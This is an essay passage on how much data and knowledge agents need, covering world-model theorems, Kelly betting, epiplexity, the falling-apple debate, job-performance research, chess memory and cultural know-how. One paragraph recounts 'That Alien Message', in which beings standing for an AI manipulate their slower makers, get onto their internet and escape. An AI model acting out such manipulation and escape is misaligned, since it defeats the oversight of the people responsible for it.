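In Zhu's definition, a generalist agent knows its task but has to infer what kind of environment it is in, like a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. Richens and colleagues argue that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with changes to its environment than to cope with new goals in a fixed one, because coping with changes requires knowing which features of the world cause which others.

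*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to find out which world they are in. It proves that if two worlds call for different actions in the same situation, a nearly optimal agent must reach that situation with different memory contents in each world. The test world is a corridor that leads to a fork, with the target at the end of either the upper or the lower arm. The "up" and "down" commands work normally in one version of this world and are swapped in the other. The agent knows which target it wants but not which version it is in.

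Agents without memory reached the target 19 percent of the time. Always picking the same command would have given them 50 percent, but training gave them conflicting signals, and they were often still at the fork when time ran out. Agents with memory succeeded 75 to 88 percent of the time. An agent without memory that was told the version succeeded every time.

Yamin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the version from each agent's internal state. It did no better than chance when the agents first arrived at the fork, since moving along the corridor gives no information about the vertical commands. After an agent with memory had entered an arm and come back, the classifier was right 97 to 100 percent of the time.

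At the fork, the agents lacked one bit of information. They could not have worked it out by reasoning in the corridor, but they learned it by making one move. As newcomers, they had this little left to learn because they had practiced for 5,000 episodes in a world that had only two versions. A newcomer to the town of locks would still have to find 5,000 bits after learning the square rule.

### How much information, and about what

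The theorem also does not determine how many bits the required model takes up. Narrowing a probability from anywhere between 0 and 1 to a range 0.14 wide takes log₂(1/0.14), or about 2.8 bits. A world with a million independent probabilities would therefore require about 2.8 million bits. But if a short rule generates the whole table, the agent needs only the rule and enough computing power to apply it. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, yet they determine the result of every move in more positions than anyone could list. An agent that satisfies the theorem could contain a compact theory, a huge table of specific facts, or a mixture of the two.

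It also doesn't matter whether the information came from evolution, training, a manual or a month of careful observation. Richens and colleagues add that they have proved only that the agent's pattern of choices contains the model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Real agents are also much better at some things than at others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that this limits how far the theorem's assumption can hold. They consider imperfect agents that don't randomize and that choose actions using only their goal and the current state. For any failure rate below 100 percent, there is a deep enough goal at which such an agent does worse. Small shortfalls multiply, so an agent that does 99 percent as well as possible at one subgoal will do less than 1 percent as well as possible at a goal that requires the same feat 500 times in a row. An agent like the one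 in the last row of the table, with a uniform failure rate of 0.99 at depth 10,001, is therefore hard to find in practice.

Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time. They show that an agent must have accurate information about the transitions on which it performs well, but not necessarily about the others. They also prove a tighter error bound for transitions that pass their test when the failure rate is low. In an experiment with goals of depth 100, the new bound was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the earlier one.

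To see whether the distinction mattered in practice, they put an agent with an incomplete model into a maze with 625 positions. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door. It behaved erratically and often went in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent's model was poor in much of the maze, but this didn't matter as long as its route avoided those parts.

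A drawback of the test is that the person running it needs to know the true probabilities, or at least good estimates of them. Choices that are bad in the real world may be excellent in some imaginary one, so someone who sees only the choices and assumes the agent is competent could recover a model of the imaginary world.

### What a bit is worth to a gambler

The world-model theorem identifies what a competent agent must know, but not how much it gains from knowing it. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, gave an exact answer for one kind of goal, growing a gambler's money over repeated bets. He showed that if the gambler reinvests the winnings, a private tip about each outcome can raise the money's long-run growth rate, measured in doublings per bet, by at most the mutual information between the tip and the outcome. Mutual information is the average number of bits that one thing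 reveals about another.

Suppose the gambler bets on fair coin flips at even odds and gets a signal that is right 90 percent of the time. Before the signal, she is missing 1 bit of information about the flip. Afterward, she is missing 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The signal therefore gives her about 0.53 bits per flip, and her money can grow by at most about 0.53 doublings per bet on average.

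She reaches this maximum by betting 80 percent of her money on the signal each time. A win multiplies her money by 1.8 and a loss multiplies it by 0.2. In a typical run of 20 bets, she wins 18 and loses 2, multiplying her money by 1.8¹⁸ × 0.2², or roughly 1,500. A perfect reasoner without the signal gains nothing, because no analysis of a fair coin will reveal how it will land, and the best policy at even odds is not to bet.

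Reasoning still determines how much of the available gain the gambler gets. If she overestimates the signal and thinks it is right 99 percent of the time, she will bet 98 percent of her money on each flip, and the same 18 wins and 2 losses will multiply her money by only about 87. If she bets everything each time, she has an 88 percent chance of losing it all within 20 bets. She can waste any amount of information by reasoning badly, but no reasoning can take her above the limit that the information sets.

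Information helps her only if it bears on the bet. If the signal reported flips in another casino with perfect accuracy, its mutual information with this coin would be zero, and it would be worth nothing to her. An encyclopedia containing billions of bits would be worthless to her for the same reason. Likewise, the maze agent's ignorance of places it had no reason to visit was harmless. An agent with many goals needs so much information because each new goal can make more of the world relevant.

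Kelly's result measures value in doublings of reinvested money and doesn't carry over directly to other decisions. Someone choosing between two bottles, one of which contains poison, is also missing just 1 bit, but that bit could save their life.

### Structure that a limited learner can extract

An agent may also have data that contains a pattern it lacks the computing power to find. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that accounts for this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the amount of structure that a learner with a given amount of computing power can extract from a body of data.

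To define it, they consider every program that can assign probabilities to possible data within a time limit T. They then choose the program that minimizes

length of the program + expected number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities

The epiplexity of the data is the length of the chosen program. The time-bounded entropy is the expected number of remaining bits, which is the part that looks random to this learner. A long run of fair coin flips has almost no epiplexity and high time-bounded entropy, because no program can improve on "each side is equally likely". A simple repeating pattern has little of either.

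The time limit separates this measure from Kolmogorov complexity. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program, so its output has low Kolmogorov complexity. But if such generators exist, as cryptographers believe, no fast program can predict that output, and Finzi and colleagues prove that it has almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum possible entropy for a learner with limited time.

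Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods adds up how far a network's prediction error exceeds its final level over the course of training. The total is small for random data, because the error never falls, and for simple patterns, because it falls almost at once. A large total means the network kept learning for a long time. The other method, in which one network learns from the outputs of another, is more rigorous but 2 to 10 times slower. Its estimates are typically several times lower, though the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

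Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its state and its two neighbors' states. The networks had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, they quickly learned to make the best possible predictions, so the data had little epiplexity or entropy. Under rule 30, they made no progress, which indicates that the data were almost purely random to them. Under rule 54, they kept improving as training continued, and the data had high epiplexity along with some randomness.

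There are only 256 rules of this type, so specifying any one of them takes 8 bits. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict every row exactly from those 8 bits. But a learner with limited computing power finds almost nothing to learn under one rule and a great deal under another. So the length of a world's laws is a poor guide to how much a real agent would benefit from knowing about that world.

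The order of the data also affects what a network learns. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games, putting either the moves or the final position first. When the moves come first, the network can work out the position by applying them. When the position comes first, it has to infer which moves might have led there, which is harder. Putting the position first left more unexplained randomness but also produced higher epiplexity, and networks trained this way did better at tasks outside their training data.

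Epiplexity suggests dividing what an agent knows into information that is worth storing in a model and information that is not, rather than into theory and particulars. For example, suppose a trained network must predict the code in each record of lock openings from the town where every code is a square, without seeing the other records. The square rule is worth storing because it saves 5 bits on every record. Storing a lock's code takes about 5 bits and saves 5 each time that lock appears. If each lock appears only once, there is nothing to gain. But if each lock appears 100 times, storing its code saves 500 bits, so the codes belong in the model alongside the rule, even though each is a fact about a single lock.

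For a limited learner, this division is often more useful. It explains why a successful model will contain both Newton's laws and the capital of France, since both are useful repeatedly. It also accounts for what a learner gains from computation. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started with little more than the rules and ended up with megabytes of learned parameters. It had gained almost no information as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, but it had stored a lot of reusable structure.

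The new division can't fully replace the old one, because epiplexity is a single number and doesn't measure how much of a model consists of compact rules and how much consists of frequently used facts. Finzi and colleagues report that the epiplexity of a typical dataset is orders of magnitude smaller than its random content. But the smaller part includes every particular fact that recurs often enough to be worth storing, so this result doesn't by itself show that a small amount of theory is enough to explain a lot.

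Epiplexity also doesn't depend on an agent's goals. Finzi and colleagues caution that it measures how much structure a model has extracted, and doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with any specific task. Conversely, a safe's combination that appears once in a billion records counts as randomness, even for an agent whose only goal is to open that safe.

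## Thought experiments about learning a great deal from very little data

General limits on learning don't show how much an agent could learn from one particular piece of evidence, such as a few frames of video. Much of this argument goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, used it to argue that even the best human scientists learn far less from their observations than they could.

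### The message and the apple

In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 by today's standards, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one per second, each becoming either brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256, so that each change carries one bit. The changes stop after 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half. Researchers notice that the bits nearly repeat at regular intervals and conclude that they form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, with 32 bits in each cell. One of the two surviving theories is that the grid is a picture projected from a five-dimensional space. A second grid arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that. By comparing the three, physicists work out much of how objects move in the senders' universe, and later grids look about as they expect.

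The people in the story stand for an AI, and the slow, rather dim aliens stand for its makers. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the time it saw the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

The argument has four premises:

1. A few frames of video contain millions of bits.
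2. The laws of physics take very few bits to state.
3. An ideal reasoner considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight, as Solomonoff's predictor does.
4. What the camera records depends on the laws, so the frames are evidence about them.

The first two premises are fairly safe. An uncompressed frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, holds about 7.4 million bits, so three frames hold about 22 million. Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) puts the laws of physics at about 500 bits. That guess is probably low, because current physics has about 26 constants that physicists have to measure rather than derive, and at 20 to 30 bits each these alone would take up 520 to 780 bits. But even 10,000 bits would be less than 0.05% of 22 million.

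The third premise makes one reading of the conclusion trivial. Solomonoff's predictor assigns general relativity some probability before it receives any data, so "considering" the theory has to mean assigning it a non-negligible probability.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. *That Alien Message* itself concedes that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. So the 22 million bits matter only to the extent that they carry information about gravity.

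### Einstein's evidence

Yudkowsky offered a real case in *Einstein's Speed* (2008). Einstein had almost no data on where Newton's theory of gravity goes wrong, but he did have the other laws of physics. Nobody in a closed room can tell how fast the room is moving, and Einstein thought the same should hold for acceleration. Physicists also knew that an object's resistance to being pushed exactly matches the pull of gravity on it, which would make sense if gravity were a kind of inertia. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein learned the general character of physical law from the laws he knew and used it to predict another one.

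A companion essay, *Einstein's Arrogance*, adds that picking the right hypothesis out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, so Einstein must have had enough evidence to single out his equations by the time he first wrote them down. A commenter objected that Einstein may have been lucky, since most theorists who feel sure of a theory turn out to be wrong. Yudkowsky answers in *Einstein's Speed* that there are too many possible theories for luck to be a good explanation, and that Einstein succeeded several times in a row.

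Yudkowsky originally wrote in the essay that, as far as he knew, Einstein used the orbit of Mercury only to check his finished theory. In a comment, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that Einstein had pursued a wrong approach from 1913 to 1915, and abandoned it partly because it gave too small a shift in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. In *Lessons from Einstein’s 1915 discovery of general relativity*, Smolin (2015) rejects another popular version of the history, that Einstein simply followed beautiful mathematics. Smolin argues that Einstein followed physical insights, which came from demanding a coherent account of how nature works.

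Even with these corrections, Einstein needed very little new data, but he started with laws that compressed a great deal of earlier data. Maxwell's equations, for example, summarize decades of experiments on electricity and magnetism. An AI that has seen only an apple has no such laws to generalize from.

### What a camera could reveal about gravity

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Titotal grants that a superintelligence would have no trouble with the mathematics, and that the first few frames would rule out a vast number of possible worlds. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, the AI could infer that the apple was a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame would let it start thinking about acceleration.

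Any three heights fit some constant acceleration, so the AI needs at least a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant. Once it has confirmed this, the next thousand frames add little.

Many theories predict constant acceleration. As titotal points out, the camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground could exert a constant force on everything, or objects could naturally speed up. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture that is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. Two apples falling side by side also don't visibly move toward each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract.

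The apples attract each other, but far too weakly for a webcam to detect. The table gives rough sizes for four effects, assuming 30 frames per second and pixels that each cover 1 millimeter of the scene.

| Effect | Size | In pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Extra distance the apple falls between frames 2 and 3, compared with frames 1 and 2 | 1.1 cm | 11 |
| Movement of each of two 0.1 kg apples, half a meter apart, due to their mutual attraction over 10 seconds | 1.3 nanometers | About a millionth |
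| Effect of gravity getting stronger closer to the Earth, over a one-meter fall | 50 nanometers | 1/20,000 |
| Difference between Newton's theory and general relativity, over a one-meter fall | About 10⁻¹⁶ m | About 10⁻¹³ |

Titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, billions of times stronger than the gravitational attraction between the two apples. (The post's figure for that attraction is about ten times too small because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the argument.) Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 18th century, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out drafts.

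A camera with more pixels would not help much, because fifty nanometers is about a tenth of a wavelength of visible light, and a lens blurs detail that small. The last difference in the table is less than a tenth of the width of a proton. Astronomers instead found evidence for general relativity in Mercury's orbit, which turns by 43 arcseconds per century (about a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicts, and in the Sun's bending of passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds.

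According to general relativity, nobody in a small enough room can distinguish gravity from acceleration over a short enough time. If the theory is right, a brief video of a falling apple can't rule out the rival explanation that the apple is in an accelerating spaceship.

### Could simplicity settle it?

When the data favor no theory, an ideal reasoner relies on its prior. In a discussion below the post, one commenter, who was not defending the three-frame claim itself, argued that Newton's theory should not automatically rank above general relativity, because both predict what the camera records. General relativity is much harder to calculate with, but a simplicity prior is based on how long a theory takes to state, and Einstein's central equation fits on one line. In reply, titotal agreed that general relativity could be the simplest account of everything Einstein knew, but doubted that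 it would be the simplest account of three frames.

The disagreement depends on a small difference in the theories' lengths, measured in bits. Under the universal prior, each extra bit halves a theory's weight. If general relativity takes 10 bits more than Newton's theory, it starts about a thousand times less likely, and one could still take it seriously. If it takes 100 bits more, it starts about 10³⁰ times less likely, and the frames don't reduce that difference. The choice of reference machine can easily change the difference by 100 bits, so nobody can say which case is right without first choosing a machine. The rule "things accelerate downward at a constant rate" is probably shorter than either theory, so it would start out more likely than both.

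Other commenters looked for evidence in the apple itself. They argued that a purely Newtonian world would have no chemistry as we know it, and so no apples, so seeing an apple might lead an ideal reasoner to richer laws. But titotal had anticipated this argument by using computer graphics for both the apple and the grass pictured in the post, and the software that produced them contained neither theory of gravity. Commenters answered that the graphics must also have come from somewhere, and that a reasoner could ask which laws produce beings who make pictures of apples. This is a good answer for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, which could simulate one universe after another and look for such beings.

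A more practical suggestion was to study the light. Shadows and water droplets reveal something about how light travels, and a good theory of light leads toward relativity, as it did for Einstein. But a webcam records only three color values per pixel, too few to reconstruct a spectrum. A few frames of a real scene might still contain more physics than the apple's motion suggests, but nobody has shown that they contain enough to infer relativity.

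No one has demonstrated this kind of learning on a smaller scale either. A 2009 post, *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, cited as evidence for Yudkowsky's claim a program that had found physical laws in data. But the program's makers had told it what kind of law to look for, and the situation was well suited to the search. Yudkowsky called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agreed that it didn't support his claim.

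### Three limits on inference

The falling apple illustrates one limit on reasoning, which is that the data may not distinguish between hypotheses. An agent can overcome this limit by making a different kind of observation. Intelligence helps a great deal in choosing the observation, because a clever agent will think of an experiment for which the hypotheses predict different results. The agent still has to carry out the experiment or find someone who already has.

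Another limit is that some facts don't follow from any general law. A 12-character password chosen at random from the 94 characters on a keyboard contains about 79 bits of information, and a complete theory of physics supplies none of them. General knowledge suggests that a city's streets will connect and that there will be bridges over its river, but not which bank the hospital is on. *Algorithmic complexity*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, makes the same point about the Earth, which takes far more bits to describe than the laws of physics. An experiment in a distant laboratory won't help determine such facts unless it picks up some trace of them.

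To predict pixels, the webcam AI needs a description of the camera, the apple and the lighting as well as the laws of physics. One of titotal's commenters noted that this description would be much longer than the laws. An ideal reasoner minimizes the combined length of the two, so it may accept more complicated laws if they make the scene easier to describe.

Finally, a computation may be infeasible even when the agent has all the information it needs. A hash function turns a string of any length into a code of fixed length. It is easy to compute, but if it is secure, nobody can feasibly work backward from the code to the string. Suppose someone picks a random string of 200 bits. No law implies which string she picked. She then publishes its hash, which is 4,096 bits long. Almost certainly, no other 200-bit string has the same hash, so the agent's data now determine the answer. With unlimited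 computing power, the agent could find it by trying every string. A real machine that tested a billion billion strings per second would need about 5 × 10³⁴ years to try them all.

A tiny program that contains the secret string can give the answer instantly. Any other agent, however intelligent, can match it only by inspecting the program or getting someone to reveal the secret. Much of physics may be like this to a lesser degree. The laws that govern a rock's atoms determine its color and hardness, but calculating these properties from the laws alone can take so much computation that it is easier to examine the rock.

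### What little data can supply

Mathematics needs no observations, so an isolated agent could develop as much of it as its computing power allowed, including the geometry behind general relativity, which Bernhard Riemann worked out before Einstein used it. An agent could also learn quickly about features that appear almost everywhere in its data, such as solid objects and three-dimensional space. It could list simple candidate laws, including general relativity, but three video frames of an apple would not give it good reason to rank that theory near the top.

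An agent that already knows the laws of physics can infer much more from a small amount of data. Astronomers can detect a planet around another star from a slight, regular dimming of the star's light, and they can tell what the star is made of from its spectrum. But as one of titotal's commenters observed, they can't work out where the islands on such a planet are, or what its inhabitants find beautiful. They can make the first two inferences only because of centuries of experiments on Earth.

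The people in *That Alien Message* have similar advantages. One early commenter noted that they can decode the grids only because they grew up in a rich world and had learned to think there. They also have half a billion years to think while three days pass for the aliens. Even with that much time, they gather information beyond the grids before they escape. They spend a long time learning about the aliens' psychology, then talk their way onto the aliens' internet and read their physics papers.

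## Evidence from people: ability, expertise and inherited know-how

Real people, like those in *That Alien Message*, bring years of accumulated information to every new problem. It would be unethical to raise a child without such information to see what intelligence alone could do, so researchers have to compare groups that already exist, such as quick and slow learners in the same job, chess masters and beginners, or explorers and the people whose land they crossed.

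### Why mental tests correlate

Psychologists use correlations to measure how closely people's scores on different mental tests go together. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 means no relationship, and a negative value, down to −1, means one score falls as the other rises. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports that 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests, and all 55 pairs of tests correlated positively. According to Utah Valley University, the psychologist Warne and a student, Burningham, looked for a general factor in 97 existing data sets from 31 countries and found one in 94 of them.

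Several explanations fit these correlations. One is a single general ability that helps with every test, which would suit the general-algorithm view. Another, described in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, is that each test requires many basic processes and any two tests share some of them. A third is mutualism, the idea that different abilities help each other grow. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports a study that measured the vocabulary and reasoning of 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. People who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. Mutualism explained these changes better than a single general factor did.

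The researchers didn't assign anyone a larger vocabulary, so something else, such as a good school, could have caused both gains. But if mutualism is right, ability helps people acquire knowledge, and that knowledge in turn produces part of what tests later measure as general ability.

### Ability, knowledge and good work

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarized 85 years of research on how well employers can predict job performance. They reported a correlation of .51 between tests of general mental ability and performance in jobs of medium complexity, based on a study for the US Department of Labor of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. If this is right, an applicant who scores higher than 84 percent of the others will perform, on average, at about the 70th percentile. The correlation was .23 in unskilled jobs and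 .58 in professional and managerial ones, so ability seems to matter more when there is more to learn or work out.

The figure of .51 is much higher than the raw correlation of .28. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues traced the steps from .28 to .51. The first step corrected for error in supervisors' ratings. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and this noise weakens any correlation with the ratings. Dividing .28 by the square root of .60, an estimate of the ratings' reliability, gives .36.

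The second step corrected for range restriction. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who scores the most, because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, if employers hire mostly able applicants, ability varies less among employees than among applicants, so it correlates less strongly with performance. The original analysis assumed that scores varied 1.5 times as much among applicants as among employees, which raised the correlation from .36 to .51.

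Sackett and colleagues found this assumption implausible. The employers hadn't used the test scores in hiring, so the range could shrink this much only if whatever they did use had a correlation of at least .80 with the test. The highest correlations that Sackett and colleagues could find between ability tests and other hiring methods were around .50. They left the second correction out and combined the data with other studies, which gave them an estimate of .31. They revised other estimates as well:

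| Predictor of job performance | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General mental ability | .51 | .31 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 |
| Sample of the work itself | .54 | .33 |
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 |

In the newer figures, job knowledge predicts performance better than general ability does. But Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking flawed and misleading, partly because differences between predictors may reflect different amounts of range restriction. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* also defends the old corrections and the higher estimate for ability. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) finds a lower correlation, .22, across 153 samples from this century with 40,740 people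 in all. Ability predicts performance by any of these estimates, but even a correlation of .51 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation.

Some of the same researchers also used path analysis to study how ability helps. This method starts with a diagram of assumed causes and uses correlations to estimate the strength of each arrow. Here, arrows run from ability to job knowledge, from job knowledge to performance, and directly from ability to performance. *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance* (Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge, 1986) applied the method to four studies with a total of 1,474 workers, who averaged two to three years of experience. Job knowledge had the strongest effect on how well people performed samples of their work. Ability and experience both helped mainly by increasing knowledge, and ability had a stronger effect on knowledge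 when the researchers compared people with equal experience.

Schmidt and Hunter estimated that about five-sixths of the total effect of ability on performance in nonsupervisory jobs ran through job knowledge. For supervisors, the share was about two-thirds. *The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship* reports a similar pattern in a smaller study of people who were new to the work. In that study, 200 undergraduates took an ability test and a job knowledge test and then ran a simulated truck-dispatching office. Their knowledge predicted their performance better than their ability did, and it accounted for the effect of ability.

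Both sides can use these results, because knowledge is the more direct cause of good work and ability determines how quickly people acquire it. Suppose Ana and Ben start work repairing washing machines, and Ana learns to recognize ten faults a week while Ben learns five. After 20 weeks, Ana knows 200 faults and Ben knows 100, so she fixes more machines. If Ana gives Ben her notes, he may do just as well, because her advantage was knowing more faults. But when a new range of machines arrives, Ana will pull ahead again because she learns faster.

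Path analysis can't show which way causation runs, because the researchers choose the directions in advance. Good workers might get more varied assignments and learn more from them, in which case performance would also increase knowledge. A written test of job knowledge also resembles an ability test, so some people may do well on both simply because they are good at tests.

### What everyone in a society already has

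Range restriction also limits what these studies can show about inherited information. Everyone in an accounting office can read and use Arabic numerals, so these skills don't correlate with performance there, even though nobody could do the work without them.

Schmidt and Hunter report a correlation of only .10 between years of education and job performance, but they caution that this doesn't make education irrelevant. Applicants for a typical semi-skilled job might have between 9 and 12 years of schooling, so the correlation reflects the value of a few extra years. Someone with no schooling, no numerals and no shared language would not be in the sample. People who share a culture have inherited much the same information, so comparisons among them understate how much it contributes.

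The same reasoning applies to brains, because every employee in these studies had a human one. If the samples had included a few chimpanzees, the correlation between mental ability and job performance would have been much higher. Studies within one society can explain why one accountant is better than another, but not how much accounting depends on human brains and how much on human culture.

### Chess positions, real and random

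Stored knowledge is easier to study in chess because masters know a great deal that beginners don't. In experiments by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, masters looked at a position from a real game for about five seconds and could reconstruct it almost perfectly. Chase and Simon (1973) tested whether masters simply have remarkable memories by also showing players boards with the same number of pieces placed at random. On these boards, the master did no better than the weaker players. Matuschak notes in *Chase and Simon* that the study had only three participants: a master, an advanced player and a beginner. But related tests gave similar results. Good amateurs could replace about half the pieces from real positions and novices about a third, whereas everyone from master to novice could place only three or four pieces from random ones.

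Chase and Simon concluded that chess masters remember positions as chunks, which are familiar groups of pieces. Like anyone else, a master can hold only about five chunks in short-term memory, but those five may cover 20 pieces. A master is commonly estimated to know about 50,000 chunks, so identifying one takes about 15.6 bits and identifying five takes about 78. Recording the 20 pieces individually would take about 192 bits, because each piece is one of 12 kinds on one of 64 squares, which takes log₂(768), or about 9.6 bits. These figures are rough, since some pieces and chunks are much more common than others, but they illustrate how stored patterns let a master remember more with the same capacity.

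*Chess as a Behavioral Model* (2013) likewise reports that chess masters' general memory is no better than the average person's, even among those who can play many games at once without seeing the boards. A neural network that compresses chess positions, described in *Optimal forgetting*, also reproduces the main result without any special memory ability. With more experience, the network became much more accurate on real positions but only slightly more accurate on random ones.

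Masters do have a modest advantage on random boards, contrary to the claim that they have none. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) covers 45 studies of experts and novices in chess, music, programming, sports and other fields. The experts did better on scrambled material in 49 of 55 comparisons. Across the 28 samples with enough data, which included 903 people, the correlation between expertise and recall was .41. It fell to .29 when Sala and Gobet corrected for studies with weak results that probably went unpublished. They attribute the advantage to the few familiar patterns that still turn up by chance after scrambling, since experts know more patterns.

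Other researchers have questioned how far chunks explain chess skill. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, found that chess players' chunks differed from those of non-players, and that stronger players had larger chunks. But remembering a position and finding a good move in it are different abilities. Masters might recall more because of the knowledge that helps them win, or only because they have spent thousands of hours looking at chessboards.

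Chess is also an odd source of evidence about world-specific information, because its rules determine the best move in every position. Much of what a master knows is the saved result of computation that other people did over centuries of play and analysis. Only part of it, such as which openings are popular, is information about the world that the rules don't determine. The recall experiments are good evidence that a skilled person relies on a large store of patterns, but they don't show that those patterns couldn't have been worked out from the rules.

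### Does training in one field help in another?

In one famous case, practice at one task hardly improved performance at a similar one, which would be surprising if skill came mainly from a general way of thinking. In 1980, K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student with an ordinary memory who practiced repeating strings of digits for more than 230 hours. The longest string he could repeat grew from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner, and he memorized many groups of digits as running times. But when the researchers gave him letters, he could still repeat only about six.

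Chess lessons produced similarly little transfer in a large English trial. John Jerrim and colleagues assigned 100 primary schools, with about 4,000 pupils, either to give weekly chess lessons for a year or to carry on as usual. A year after the lessons ended, the pupils who had taken them were no better at mathematics than the others. Work experience doesn't transfer much either. Schmidt and Hunter report that people's amount of job experience is almost unrelated to how well they do in training programs that teach new skills, with a correlation of .01. They found that general mental ability best predicted such learning.

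This is a problem for the view that general intelligence is just a large collection of specific skills, because having those skills apparently does little to help people learn the next one faster. But chess problems and digit strings are narrow kinds of data, whereas the general-data view attributes broad competence to broad experience. Schooling is a better test of that view. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people that estimated the effect of education on intelligence test scores, using evidence such as changes in school-leaving age. Each extra year of education raised scores by about 1 to 5 IQ points.

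That result can't show whether school improves reasoning itself or teaches many separate skills that the tests require. Either way, a broad education helped pupils on tests they had not been specifically trained for. Training people in one activity for a few dozen hours, by contrast, can show only that one activity is not enough.

### Know-how that people inherit

Comparisons between cultures avoid a problem with comparing office workers, who can all read. In The Secret of Our Success, Joseph Henrich argues that people owe most of their success to information that earlier generations accumulated, and that individuals are surprisingly helpless without it. One of his main examples is a group of European explorers who ran out of food in the Australian interior.

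In April 1861, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King returned to their depot at Cooper Creek after walking to the north coast. The rest of their party had left that morning. The three men tried to live off the land, and the local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers eventually found the plant themselves and collected and ground a large amount of it. They ate their fill every day but grew steadily weaker, and Burke and Wills died. King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party arrived in September.

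Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The traditional preparation includes steps that reduce the danger, such as rinsing the flour with plenty of water. The explorers had copied the grinding but not the whole procedure, and this probably contributed to their deaths. They were not stupid, and they had a strong motive to solve the problem, but feeling full after a meal did not help them work out which step was missing.

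Manioc, a root crop that many people in the Amazon eat, is even harder to figure out. Some varieties release cyanide, and families prepare them over several days by scraping, grating, washing, boiling and waiting. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but someone who relies on it may poison themselves over years. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* recounts Henrich's point that people who carry out these steps don't know why they work. A clever cook who dropped the steps with no visible purpose would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong for a long time, so in this case copying works better than reasoning from one's own experience.

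These cases are good evidence that people depend on inherited know-how, but they can't show how much. Burke was an inexperienced leader who made several poor decisions, and other Europeans crossed the continent and survived. We also don't know how the Yandruwandha's ancestors or the first manioc farmers arrived at their methods. Some of them may have reasoned carefully about what made people ill, even if their descendants no longer know the reasons.

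### The wheel that improved

Maxime Derex and colleagues tried to observe this process in a laboratory in 2019. They gave students in Lille a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each, and asked them to make it roll down a one-meter track as fast as possible. The wheel picks up speed more easily if the weights are close to the hub, and it gets a better start if they are placed so that its center of mass tips it forward.

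The students worked in chains of five, with 14 chains in each of two versions of the experiment. Each student had five attempts and then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student. By the end of the chains, the wheels were moving close to their maximum speed of 154 meters per hour. But when Derex and colleagues showed the students pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster, later students did no better than earlier ones. In the other version, students also passed on a written theory. This didn't help, and many of the theories covered only one of the two principles, which led later students to neglect the other.

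The experiment shows that a device can improve as it passes from one person to the next without a matching improvement in understanding. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of research on cultural evolution, likewise concludes from several studies that people need only copy the solutions that work best.

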